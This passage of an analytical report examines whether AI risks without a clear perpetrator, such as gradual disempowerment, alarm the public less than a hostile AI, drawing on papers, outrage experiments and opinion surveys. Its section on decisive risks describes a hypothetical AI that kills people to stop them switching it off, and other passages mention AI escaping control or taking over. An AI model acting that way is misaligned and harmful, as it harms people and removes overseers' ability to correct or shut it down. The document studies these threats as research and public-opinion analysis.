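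Finally, states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. The researchers compare a future AI-run state to rentier states, which depend less on their citizens because they live on income such as oil revenue. A government that taxed AI profits and used AI for administration and policing might also depend less on its citizens. Elections could continue but matter less and less. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, so strong institutions may survive when a state depends less on taxpayers.

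Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy system to correct a failing one can shift the problem elsewhere. If people lose their wages, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens who used to fund the government would then depend on it for money, which gives the state leverage over them. If the government regulates AI-made media to protect culture, it gains control over what people hear about the government. If voters are given more power, AI-made media that change what voters want have more influence over the state. Companies can also spend their profits from automation on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did with its own profits for decades.

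Each step is plausible, but the researchers do not estimate how likely the steps are or how strong each effect would be. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Every AI system in the scenario could do exactly what its user asks, so making individual systems obedient would not be enough.

### Decisive risks and Gilbert's four features

A decisive risk is a catastrophe that comes as one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a powerful system. Kasirzadeh illustrates it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI might kill people to stop them from switching it off, or turn their bodies into paperclips. It bears them no malice, but it acts against them to reach its goal, which makes it a perpetrator if people are willing to see a machine as one.

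Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, and sudden loss of control as caused by a single AI. Chin labels the intent behind sudden loss "variable" because a system needs only the competence to carry out a catastrophic plan. The table applies Gilbert's features to both kinds of risk. Its entries are rough judgments, especially for moral offence.

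| Risk | Does an agent intend the harm? | Moral offence | Near in time | Sudden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive AI risk | Yes, as a means to its goal | Strong once it harms people | Disputed | Yes |
| Accumulative AI risk | Some harms, but not the collapse | Strong for fakes and spying | Partly | Slow build-up, sudden collapse |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Slight or divided | Partly | No |
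| Climate change | No | Divided | Partly | Mostly not |

Gilbert's theory therefore predicts the most alarm about decisive risks and the least about gradual disempowerment. But the two differ in suddenness as well as intent, as terrorism and climate change do.

A better test would vary intent and speed separately. Chin's historical example of gradual loss of control is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when a large sell order and the trading algorithms that reacted to it wiped almost $1 trillion off American share values. Prices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, yet Chin presents the crash as a result of algorithms interacting in a market that had taken years to automate. The opposite case would be an AI that secretly plotted for decades to increase its influence, like the hostile country that slowly warms the planet.

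### How far AI resembles climate change

Kasirzadeh compares accumulative AI risk to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly. Competition discourages restraint in both cases. But carbon dioxide adds up in one atmosphere according to well-understood physics, while job losses, fake videos and surveillance add up only if they make one another worse, and societies may repair some of the damage along the way.

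AI also has two features that, on Gilbert's account, should make it more alarming than climate change. First, a culprit should be easier to find. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), seven large American technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research. Anyone who talks to a chatbot can see whose product it is, while few drivers know who drilled the oil in their tank, even though oil companies are well known. Second, AI changes faster than the climate. People can compare this year's systems with those they used a few years ago, while the planet's average temperature rises by a fraction of a degree in a decade.

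Scientists can track climate change by measuring temperature and the concentration of carbon dioxide, and governments can see that they are missing their target. Human influence over society has no agreed measure. Kulveit and colleagues say that researchers lack outside reference points for it, and propose tracking such things as AI's share of GDP, the proportion of popular content that humans create and the complexity of legislation. All of these could change without people losing any control. Laws, for instance, can become more complex because the world does. Without an agreed measure, a company can deny that anything is wrong more easily than an oil company can deny that the planet is warming. But the climate record shows that a good measure does not guarantee good policy.

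The most important difference may be that warming does not take away people's ability to stop it. Voters in a warmer country can still elect a government that closes coal plants, but gradual disempowerment would reduce voters' power over what their government does.

### The missing resistance

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would let matters get that far. He criticises Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, for depicting a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says that feedback in their scenarios only makes things worse, whereas real societies also have feedback that slows a process down, because people who suffer from a change organise against it.

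Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which rioters broke threshing machines. He sees early signs of similar resistance today in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and American screenwriters' demands in 2023 for rules on AI. He grants that none of this is large enough to halt AI. But many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation.

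He also argues that people respond to what they think is happening, even if they are wrong. A sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, whether AI really caused a company's layoffs matters less than whom the public holds responsible. This is a serious problem for the argument about alarm. A researcher may attribute job losses to competition that nobody controls, while a worker who lost her job sees a manager who chose to replace her. The lack of a perpetrator in the researcher's analysis would then not calm her.

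People might react before the danger arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which responses to an expected AI breakthrough become strong enough to redirect AI itself. A warning of catastrophe could then prevent it. He also expects the outcome to vary between countries. The European Union, with its tradition of protecting workers, may absorb job losses better than the United States, and the Chinese state can control deployment more tightly. This counts against the prediction by Kulveit and colleagues that disempowerment would be global.

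Jedlička does not predict that resistance will win. Some people will become attached to AI companions or depend on AI companies for their income, and he imagines these "AI-loyalists" in conflict with radical opponents. A failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. Humanity has escaped earlier technological traps, but he warns that this may have been luck and that AI more intelligent than people could disrupt the usual ways of recovering.

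Jedlička's criticism slightly overstates how passive people are in the scenarios. In Kasirzadeh's paper, citizens resist surveillance and crowds protest when essential systems fail, but their resistance leads to more surveillance or adds to the chaos without fixing anything. His objection is a strong argument against the idea of a smooth decline but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, because he gives no estimate of how often resistance succeeds, and the Luddites did not stop the power loom.

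### What alarm could and could not correct

Kulveit and colleagues expected readers to ask why people would not notice the problem and stop it. Several of their answers depend on weak alarm. Economic growth, lower crime and efficient public services could hide people's loss of influence. People may welcome AI companions that offer them endless patience and affection, and society will need time to learn the dangers, as it did with spam and addictive video games. Companies can also use their wealth to make the public more favourable to automation. Thoroughly alarmed people would be more willing to give up conveniences, demand better measurements and distrust the advertising. But they would have to be alarmed about the right thing, since someone who is terrified of killer robots may still welcome AI running the tax office.

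Competition, by contrast, would remain an obstacle even in a frightened society. An alarmed manager who refuses to automate may still lose customers to a rival. Countries face the same choice. If some give up the economic gains of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies may end up being those whose people have the least power. Kulveit and colleagues quote a study of competition between states: "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Alarm could persuade governments to sign an agreement that binds everyone, but they would still have to negotiate and enforce it.

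Workers and voters also lose leverage, however alarmed they are. A strike does little harm to a firm that can run without its staff, and a tax revolt does little to a state funded by AI profits. A government with autonomous weapons may not need soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and AI surveillance could help it break up protests before they grow. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that by the end of this process humans would be unable to reverse the changes, because almost all the "people" doing anything in the world, most of them machines, would not want the changes reversed.

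Remedies can shift the problem even when the public is alarmed. A frightened public might make this worse by giving the state sweeping powers over AI and the media, which later governments could use against the public.

Shulman suggested that people could use AI to correct such problems without protest or much alarm. He argued that if they had AI that mostly did what they wanted, they would immediately use it to build better AI and to reverse harms such as manipulation by websites that maximise clicks. He therefore thought a long period of partial failure was unlikely, and that people would either fix the problem or lose nearly all control. But a company that profits from the clicks may not want to use its AI to reverse the manipulation, so Shulman's solution still depends on who controls the technology.

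The effect of alarm therefore depends on when it comes. As long as companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, frightened citizens can strike, vote and press for international agreements. Once companies and governments no longer need them, the same fear might change very little. Jedlička allows that disempowerment could proceed for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about leverage, it could come too late.

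## Whether harm done by algorithms provokes less outrage

Whether people would resist harmful AI in time depends partly on how angry they get when a machine causes harm. Psychologists have tested this with two versions of the same story, one in which a person causes the damage and one in which a machine does.

Many of the stories are about hiring, where optimization has already produced a biased system. Amazon built a machine-learning system to rate job applicants, and it marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Such a system can learn to prefer men by copying past decisions that favoured them, even if nobody at the company wants it to. Amazon scrapped the system and says it never used it.

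### Discrimination in hiring

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran the best-known experiments, published in 2022 as *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. They predicted that an algorithm would cause less outrage than a person, because people would not think it dislikes women. They also saw reasons why it might cause more, since an algorithm can reject thousands of applicants and its use in hiring was still unusual.

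In the main test, 770 Americans read about AeonTech, a fictional technology company that hired almost no women. An audit had traced this to the first stage of hiring, when each applicant was given one to five stars. Half the participants read that a human resources specialist had systematically given women fewer stars, and half read that a self-learning algorithm had. They then rated their anger, outrage and disgust at the discrimination. The table also includes results from two further experiments on the same company, and all ratings are on scales from 0 to 100.

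| Rating | Human specialist | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the discrimination | 73 | 61 |
| Prejudiced motive | 75 | 59 |
| Discrimination was intentional | 75 | 54 |
| Outrage at the company before the discrimination came to light | 11 | 24 |
| Outrage at the company afterwards | 60 | 65 |
| Company liable for intentional discrimination | 67 | 49 |

Outrage at the discrimination was 12 points lower when an algorithm was responsible, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Once the researchers controlled for how much prejudice participants perceived, the type of culprit had no detectable effect on outrage. This agrees with Gilbert's claim that people mind harm less when nobody intends it. But the algorithm still provoked considerable outrage, and many participants thought it was prejudiced.

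Because this analysis relies on correlations, Bigman and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied the apparent motive. Of 783 people from the United States and Canada, some read that the algorithm came from a firm run by men and known for its hostility to women, and others that it came from a firm run by women that treated both sexes equally. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 5.83 for the sexist firm's algorithm, 4.96 for the egalitarian firm's and 5.85 for a human discriminator. People were therefore about as outraged by an algorithm as by a human when they knew a sexist firm was behind it, although some of that outrage may have been at the firm's treatment of its own staff.

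The reduction in outrage also appeared for discrimination by race and age, but its size ranged from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations across five replications. The smallest effect came from the largest sample, about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population. In that sample, the reduction was clear among men but only borderline among women, the group the algorithm harmed. If victims are less forgiving than bystanders, people may react more strongly to an AI system that threatens everyone than these experiments suggest.

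Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger reduction in outrage, so ignorance of the technology does not seem to explain the effect. The employees also rated how worried they would be about such discrimination at their own company. Their answers showed no significant difference between the human and the algorithm, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest one. Still, worry is closer to alarm than outrage is, and the algorithm's lack of a motive lowered outrage without clearly lowering worry.

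### What happens to the company

People can still blame a company that uses an algorithm. In one study, 458 people were angrier at AeonTech if it screened applicants with an algorithm rather than a human specialist, even before they heard of any discrimination. News of the discrimination then raised their anger by 41 points for the algorithm and 49 for the specialist, and the final levels did not differ significantly. The smaller increase for the algorithm supports the theory about motives, but a politician or a chief executive would care more about the final level of anger.

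When 211 other people judged two companies side by side, they were slightly less harsh on the one with the discriminatory algorithm. Its negative ratings averaged 54, against 60 for the company with the human discriminator. They also praised a company less for favouring women when an algorithm, rather than a person, was responsible.

The clearest benefit to the company was in legal liability. Bigman and colleagues asked 225 men to imagine that rejected women were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination under the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Agreement that the company was liable fell from 67 to 49 if an algorithm had rated the applicants. This drop is partly reasonable, since the claim required proof of prejudice and an algorithm is weaker evidence of prejudice than a biased employee is. But in 1971 the Supreme Court ruled in Griggs v. Duke Power Company that discriminatory outcomes could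 violate the act regardless of intent. Bigman and colleagues did not ask about that kind of claim, so their experiment does not show that people would clear the company of all liability.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports a similar difference between people and machines. When an AI system gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, participants blamed its developer and user more, but not the system itself.

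Other evidence conflicts with the main explanation. In *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) reported that, across four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. This was a conference poster and deserves less weight than a full paper, but one of its authors had led the research that found the opposite. Whether people see prejudice in an algorithm may depend on how a story describes the algorithm or on what they have heard about biased algorithms.

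### Judging machines by results

Discrimination is a special case because motive is much of what makes it offensive. Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, covered a much wider range of harms. They gave 5,904 people in the United States dozens of short scenarios, randomly assigning each person to a version with a human or one with a machine. Participants rated, among other things, how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the action was. The table gives some of the results.

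| What happened | Who people judged more harshly |
|---|---|
| A car swerves to avoid a falling tree and seriously injures a pedestrian | Machine |
| An attempt to evacuate a town before a tsunami fails | Machine |
| A cleaner uses an old national flag on the bathroom floor | Human |
| A songwriter plagiarises lesser-known artists | Human, slightly |
| A university recruiter is biased against African American applicants | Human |
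| A demolition crew overlooks a flag and buries it in the rubble | Neither |

According to Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, people judge a human by the harm multiplied by the perceived intention, but they judge a machine almost entirely by the harm.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people score a human's action by multiplying the harm, from 0 to 10, by the intention, from 0 to 1, and score a machine's action by halving the harm. An accident with a harm of 8 and an intention of 0.1 scores 0.8 if a human causes it and 4 if a machine does. If the intention rises to 0.9, the human's score rises to 7.2 and the machine's stays at 4. People would therefore judge the machine more harshly than the human for an accident, but less harshly for a deliberate wrong.

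On this account, lack of intent does not protect a machine from condemnation as it does a person. Many AI risks without a perpetrator would look like accidents, and people might judge them more harshly than accidents caused by humans. The hiring experiments would then have found less outrage at the algorithm because they compared it with a human specialist who seemed to be acting on prejudice. If the specialist had made an honest mistake, the algorithm might have caused more outrage.

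The principle has exceptions. Participants saw the driverless car's action as slightly more intentional than the human driver's, although neither wanted a crash. Hidalgo and colleagues note that other research found that people blame drivers more than autonomous vehicles. They suggest the results differ because the accidents in their own study had outside causes, such as the tree, rather than driving errors.

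Evidence from the trolley problem is mixed too. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes a 2015 experiment in which people expected robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person to save four. That fits the idea that people judge machines by outcomes, but when Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight difference, which could have been due to chance.

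### Who people blame for a machine's work

In three of the scenarios, an advertisement caused public outrage. People gave the company more of the responsibility when an AI system had designed the advertisement than when a human marketer had. Hidalgo and colleagues point out that managers normally delegate work partly so they can pass on the blame if it goes wrong, and a machine is less useful for this. The result suggests that when a machine does not seem to be a culprit, people look for one higher up.

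Other scenarios more closely resemble gradual disempowerment. In one, a trucking company cuts its costs by 30 per cent by replacing several local drivers with either temporary foreign drivers or autonomous trucks. People were more willing to ban the foreign drivers than the trucks. Across six further scenarios, in firms ranging from a hospital to a film studio, people also objected less when workers were replaced by technology than when they were replaced by younger workers, foreign workers or overseas contractors.

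This is some of the best evidence that people would react weakly to a slow loss of work to AI, but a missing perpetrator probably isn't the reason, because a manager chose to dismiss the workers in both versions. The researchers suggest that people may see automation as inevitable or as progress, think it exploits nobody, or be hostile to foreigners. The people reading about the drivers also had no job at stake. When the workers were teachers, participants strongly opposed replacing them with either robots or foreigners.

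### Newer AI systems

These experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots. Someone who pictured a scoring program in 2020 may now picture a system that converses, explains its reasons and carries out tasks, and such a system could seem more capable of prejudice or malice. No one seems to have published a repeat of the hiring experiments with current AI systems.

In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read a story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to a bad outcome. They rated the AI as more of a cause than the user and more to blame. They also thought the AI was better able to foresee the outcome, with an average rating of 68 against 38 for the user. They rated the likelihood of the outcome at 16 without the AI and 38 without the user, so they saw the AI's part as more necessary.

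If people think an AI system can foresee the harm it does, it begins to resemble a perpetrator, even if it has no wish to hurt anyone. But this experiment did not put a human in the AI's role. The user had done something harmless, while the AI acted last and broke a moral norm. People might have judged a human assistant just as severely for the same behaviour, so the result does not contradict the earlier finding of reduced outrage.

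### Describing AI as an agent

In an experiment with 737 Americans, Bigman and colleagues found that describing a hiring algorithm as though it had a mind did not increase outrage at it. It might have done so if machines cause less outrage because they seem to have no mind. Some participants read that the algorithm was like a human who forms tastes and chooses the people it likes, and others read that it was a tool that performs calculations. The first group rated it as more human-like (40 against 20 on a scale of 100) and more prejudiced (60 against 46), but outrage was 52 in both groups.

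The researchers think two effects cancelled out, because people also tend to trust and forgive machines that seem human. This is possible, but they did not measure trust or forgiveness. Participants may also have rated the algorithm as more prejudiced only because the text told them it had preferences, without feeling differently about what it did.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording affects a wider range of opinions. Between January and May 2026, they surveyed Americans before and after a session in which each participant read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three articles and took a comprehension test. Of 900 people, 815 passed and remained in the analysis.

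The main comparison used four sets of texts, two about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two about recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch. For each technology, one set described it in human-like terms and the other gave much the same content in plainer words. For instance, the human-like text on language models said that nobody fully understands "how they think", while the plainer one referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers chose articles that were neither for nor against AI, so that people would respond to the wording rather than to an argument.

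The surveys covered five subjects:

- whether the user, the developer or the AI was most responsible for a harm
- whether humans might lose control of AI
- whether AI would equal or replace human workers, such as doctors and teachers
- how well testing can make AI safe
- whether AI is good or bad for society

The researchers calculated 13 outcomes from the answers and compared how much each changed in the two wording groups. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the data are five times as likely if the wording has no effect as they are if it has an effect of a plausible size. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence either way. The table shows how many of the 13 outcomes fell into each category.

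| Texts compared | Evidence of no effect | Inconclusive | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both technologies combined | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Language models | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Recommendation systems | 10 | 3 | 0 |

The only sign of an effect was weak and concerned whether AI would match human teachers. With 13 outcomes, one such result could easily occur by chance. A single session of human-like wording therefore made little or no difference to most opinions.

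### What the null result leaves open

The result is less certain on the questions closest to alarm. For language models, the evidence on loss of control and on the AI's own responsibility was inconclusive, so the wording may have had a small effect on beliefs about either. Hou and colleagues also measured beliefs rather than fear or anger, and the articles were neutral explanations that gave readers little to be alarmed about. Gilbert's theory predicts that an agent makes a threat more alarming, which doesn't imply that people will fear a harmless technology because an article calls it smart.

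Another problem with the comparison of recommendation systems is that the plainer text replaced one agent with another, arguably a more suspicious one. The human-like text described the systems as "smart engines" that make predictions and influence what people buy and watch, while the plainer text said that companies use them to make predictions and to influence people strongly. Readers may have been equally concerned by both texts, which would look like no effect even if each caused more concern than a text with no agent. The excerpts about language models come closer to removing the agent, but their readers had probably encountered chatbots that call themselves "I", and a few pages of careful prose may not have changed how they thought of chatbots.

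Hou and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure over months could have effects that a single session does not. Even a small shift in opinion could matter across a whole population.

To check that a text could change opinions at all, another 97 people were given three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. There was overwhelming evidence that these readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive (Bayes factor about 147,000), and strong evidence that they lost confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). Although the articles were about catastrophe, the evidence was inconclusive on whether they changed readers' views about loss of control. There was moderate evidence that the articles did not change how responsible readers thought users and developers were for harms.

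The change in views of AI's effect on society is more reliable than the change in views on safety testing, because people answered the same question about it before and after reading. The questions about safety testing were different the second time, and everyone received them in the same order, so the questions themselves may have caused some of the change. This problem largely cancels out in the main comparison, since both wording groups answered the same questions.

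Readers of the catastrophe articles also used somewhat more human-like language when they described a chatbot conversation afterwards. The researchers call the evidence for this strong, but its Bayes factor was only 2.7, and they describe a similar value elsewhere as weak. If the effect is real, frightening content may make people see AI as more of an agent, whereas the theory is that seeing AI as an agent makes people more afraid of it.

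These articles differed from the neutral ones in subject, tone and claims about danger, so the comparison shows that content can change opinions but not how much an agent contributes to the change. A better test would describe one AI catastrophe in three versions, caused by a scheming machine, a reckless company or competition that nobody controls, with the same number of deaths, speed and likelihood in each. Participants would then report how alarmed they were as well as whom they blamed.

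## Which AI risks worry people in surveys and message tests

Researchers have asked people about many AI risks, some with an obvious villain and some without, and a machine that turns on humanity is rarely the top worry. If people react most strongly to enemies, such a machine should alarm them more than jobs lost because firms compete, but no study up to June 2026 seems to have compared the two with everything else equal.

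These surveys rarely measure alarm. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies and found that the vast majority of the questions are about people's beliefs rather than their feelings.

### Extinction and present-day harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines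 in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across topics.

In the third experiment, 4,800 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. They rated existential risks well below present harms on capability and likelihood, but about the same on impact. Reading about extinction did not change this order.

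The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline after correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such drop.

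Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about present harms, but the ratings support only the narrower claim that people think these harms are more likely. If a hostile machine were frightening enough to make people ignore the odds, as Sunstein thinks terrorism does, we might expect them to rate extinction higher. It is also odd that people gave equal ratings for impact, because extinction is worse than any amount of bias. Perhaps the scale left too little room above "very bad", or people did not take extinction seriously enough to picture it.

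The risks being compared also do not divide neatly by intent. Someone is usually behind a deepfake, while an AI system could escape human control without malice toward anyone. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, suggests that human-like descriptions may make imagined AI agents more vivid, but says their causal role still needs research. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals. The experiments do not settle whether talk of extinction diverts funding or regulators' attention.

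### Messages meant to mobilise people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random from the 18. This forces people to choose, whereas on a rating scale they can call everything important. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

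Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and their paper is a plan for mobilising the public to demand regulation of AI. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious wish to see it come last. But they also argue that campaigners should talk about everyday harms, and this view may have led them to write better messages about children than about extinction. Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could noticeably lower the theme's average. This happened with mental health, where the weak message was about an AI therapist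 that made its user doubt what was real.

The ranking also shows only that people found the extinction messages less compelling than the others. The test had no control group that read no message, so it cannot show that the extinction messages had no effect.

Intent does not explain the order. People presumably intend harm when they use weapons of mass destruction, and that theme did better than inequality, which hardly anyone intends, but worse than jobs. Jobs and children are also nearer and more familiar than extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the weak response to extinction: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and give little attention to dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. They concede that nobody has tested these explanations directly on AI.

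They also suggest that films about killer robots lead audiences to group an AI takeover with "superhero villains". If so, a villain can make a threat less alarming by making it seem fictional, whereas Gilbert saw the lack of a villain as a reason global warming causes too little alarm.

Google searches show a similar contrast. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after AI scientists and chief executives signed a public statement about the risk in May 2023. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. His story had a named victim, which made the harm feel close, and led to a lawsuit, which gave people someone to blame. However, search figures jump with the news and do not show whether interest lasts.

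### Human deceivers and machines with minds

Some survey results fit Gilbert's theory better. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), roughly 1,200 Americans rated from 1 to 7 how concerned they were about various uses and effects of AI. The averages for the two items about robots were calculated from the published distribution of answers.

| Use or effect of AI | Average concern |
|---|---|
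| Influence on elections | 5.3 |
| Manipulating people into giving up information | 5.3 |
| Threat to jobs | 4.6 |
| Antisocial children | 4.5 |
| Robots becoming sentient | 4.4 |
| Predictive policing | 4.3 |
| AI as a healthcare provider | 4.3 |
| Robots caring for the elderly | 4.0 |

The two greatest concerns usually involve a person who wants to deceive others. But scams and election meddling already happen, so familiarity could also explain the result. Sentient robots caused about as much concern as antisocial children. Views on the robots varied widely, with 22 per cent of people extremely concerned and 12 per cent not concerned at all.

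People tend to think that a mind would make AI more dangerous. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 59 per cent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience, meaning some kind of inner life, would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14 per cent disagreed. AI researchers leaned the same way, by 46 per cent to 25. A system could have a mind without wishing to do harm, and neither group reached a consensus on whether such systems would behave more morally towards people. Someone may also consider a conscious machine very dangerous but not worry about it because they doubt anyone will build one.

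### Concern and priority

Ranking AI against other problems shows its priority better than asking about AI alone. Two older surveys show how far AI used to rank behind climate change. GlobeScan's *Putting AI Concerns in Perspective* covers 29,565 people in 31 countries and territories in July and August 2023. A year later, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It compared their answers with a 2023 YouGov poll in which people chose from a list.

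| Survey | What people said | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobeScan, 2023 | It is a very serious global challenge | 64% | 26% |
| YouGov, 2023 | Picked from a list of causes of extinction | 38% | 17% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2024 | Named unprompted as a cause of extinction | 58% | 9% |

These figures fit poorly with the idea that people need an enemy to feel alarmed. Far more people named climate change, which has no mind, than named AI. A quarter of the British sample named asteroids and other cosmic events, nearly three times as many as named AI. But war and weapons of mass destruction together came first, at 75 per cent, so people were also thinking about human enemies.

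People chose AI more often when it was on the list, even though those who chose from the list mostly gave fewer answers. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until somebody mentions it, or may fear looking silly. In its earlier survey of Americans, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was around 15 per cent, although the most common answer was about 1 per cent. A 15 per cent chance of extinction would justify a good deal of alarm, so either people did not mean the number literally or they felt less alarmed than it warranted.

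People can be concerned about AI and still give it low priority, as with climate change in the United States. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several polls in which around 60 per cent of people were concerned about losing control of AI. But when the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

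By mid-2026 AI seemed to have moved up the list of public concerns. *AI becomes a top global concern* (Zhang and Johnson) describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, which the news site GZERO Media covered that June. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that the same poll found Americans increasingly worried about AI's use of resources, its ability to automate jobs and its potential to spread misinformation. Of these three risks, only misinformation normally involves someone who wants to mislead people.

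Climate change still led when pollsters asked about severity or the long term. In GlobeScan's *Climate Change, Conflict, and Poverty Emerge as the Public’s Most Urgent Global Threats* (2026), climate change, conflict and poverty were the only issues that people consistently rated as both very serious and among the most urgent. ResponsibleUs' *Global climate support weakens as energy security concerns rise* reports an Ipsos survey in which climate change was the top longer-term risk, ahead of AI. The questions and countries differ too much to measure AI's rise precisely. But these rankings, together with AI's prominence in the 2026 American election campaign, suggest that a threat can be a leading campaign issue while people consider another one more serious.

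### Distrust without malice

A comparison of AI scientists with climate scientists shows that people can think badly of a technology without suspecting anyone of malice. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) uses surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, each with more than 1,500 American adults. People answered 13 questions about climate science in 2023, and the same questions about AI science and science in general in 2024 and 2025. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is more favourable, AI science had its lowest score on unintended consequences, at 2.33 in 2025, compared with 2.99 for climate science in 2023.

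AI science scored lowest on unintended consequences, and the researchers conclude that a belief in such consequences drives the negative view of it. But AI science trailed climate science by almost as much on trustworthiness (0.65 points) and shared values (0.64) as on unintended consequences (0.66), and it trailed science in general by more on trustworthiness than on unintended consequences. So people seem to expect accidents and also to distrust those who might cause them.

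That combination fits the looser reading of Gilbert's theory, in which a careless culprit is enough to cause alarm. In the Seismic Foundation's research, 42 per cent of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent thought they did. A focus group participant from Illinois blamed "tech bros" who "just see dollar signs".

Party loyalty is one of the main rival explanations for weak concern about climate change, but it does little to explain attitudes to AI, at least until politicians take sides. Liberals rated climate science 1.32 points higher than conservatives did on average, but AI science only 0.28 points higher in 2025.

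### Risks that people overlook

People can only be alarmed by a risk they have noticed. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave each of 960 Americans one of 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Half read only what someone was using Waso for, such as finding a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and said what could go wrong. The other half also read about a failure, such as a recipe that contained nuts, and judged how likely something similar was in real life.

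Among respondents who had to think of a failure themselves, 28 per cent mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 27 per cent mentioned made-up information. Few mentioned how companies collect data or what companies fail to disclose about a system's limits. These failures happen before anyone types a question, and users see no sign of them. Gradual disempowerment would be even harder to notice, because every chatbot answer could be exactly what the user wanted.

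But few participants mentioned malicious use either, although it has a perpetrator who intends harm. This suggests that the risks people notice depend more on what they have seen for themselves than on whether anyone means harm. The result needs some caution, because most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves as the user, and people seldom imagine themselves doing harm on purpose. The sample was also unusually familiar with the technology, with 93 per cent using at least one generative AI tool.

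People can overlook a risk without dismissing it. Participants who read about a failure mostly thought it likely. They tended to rate physical harms, such as injury or death, as less likely than other harms. This may be reasonable, since physical harms are the rarest in public reports of AI incidents.

### Tools and agents among specialists

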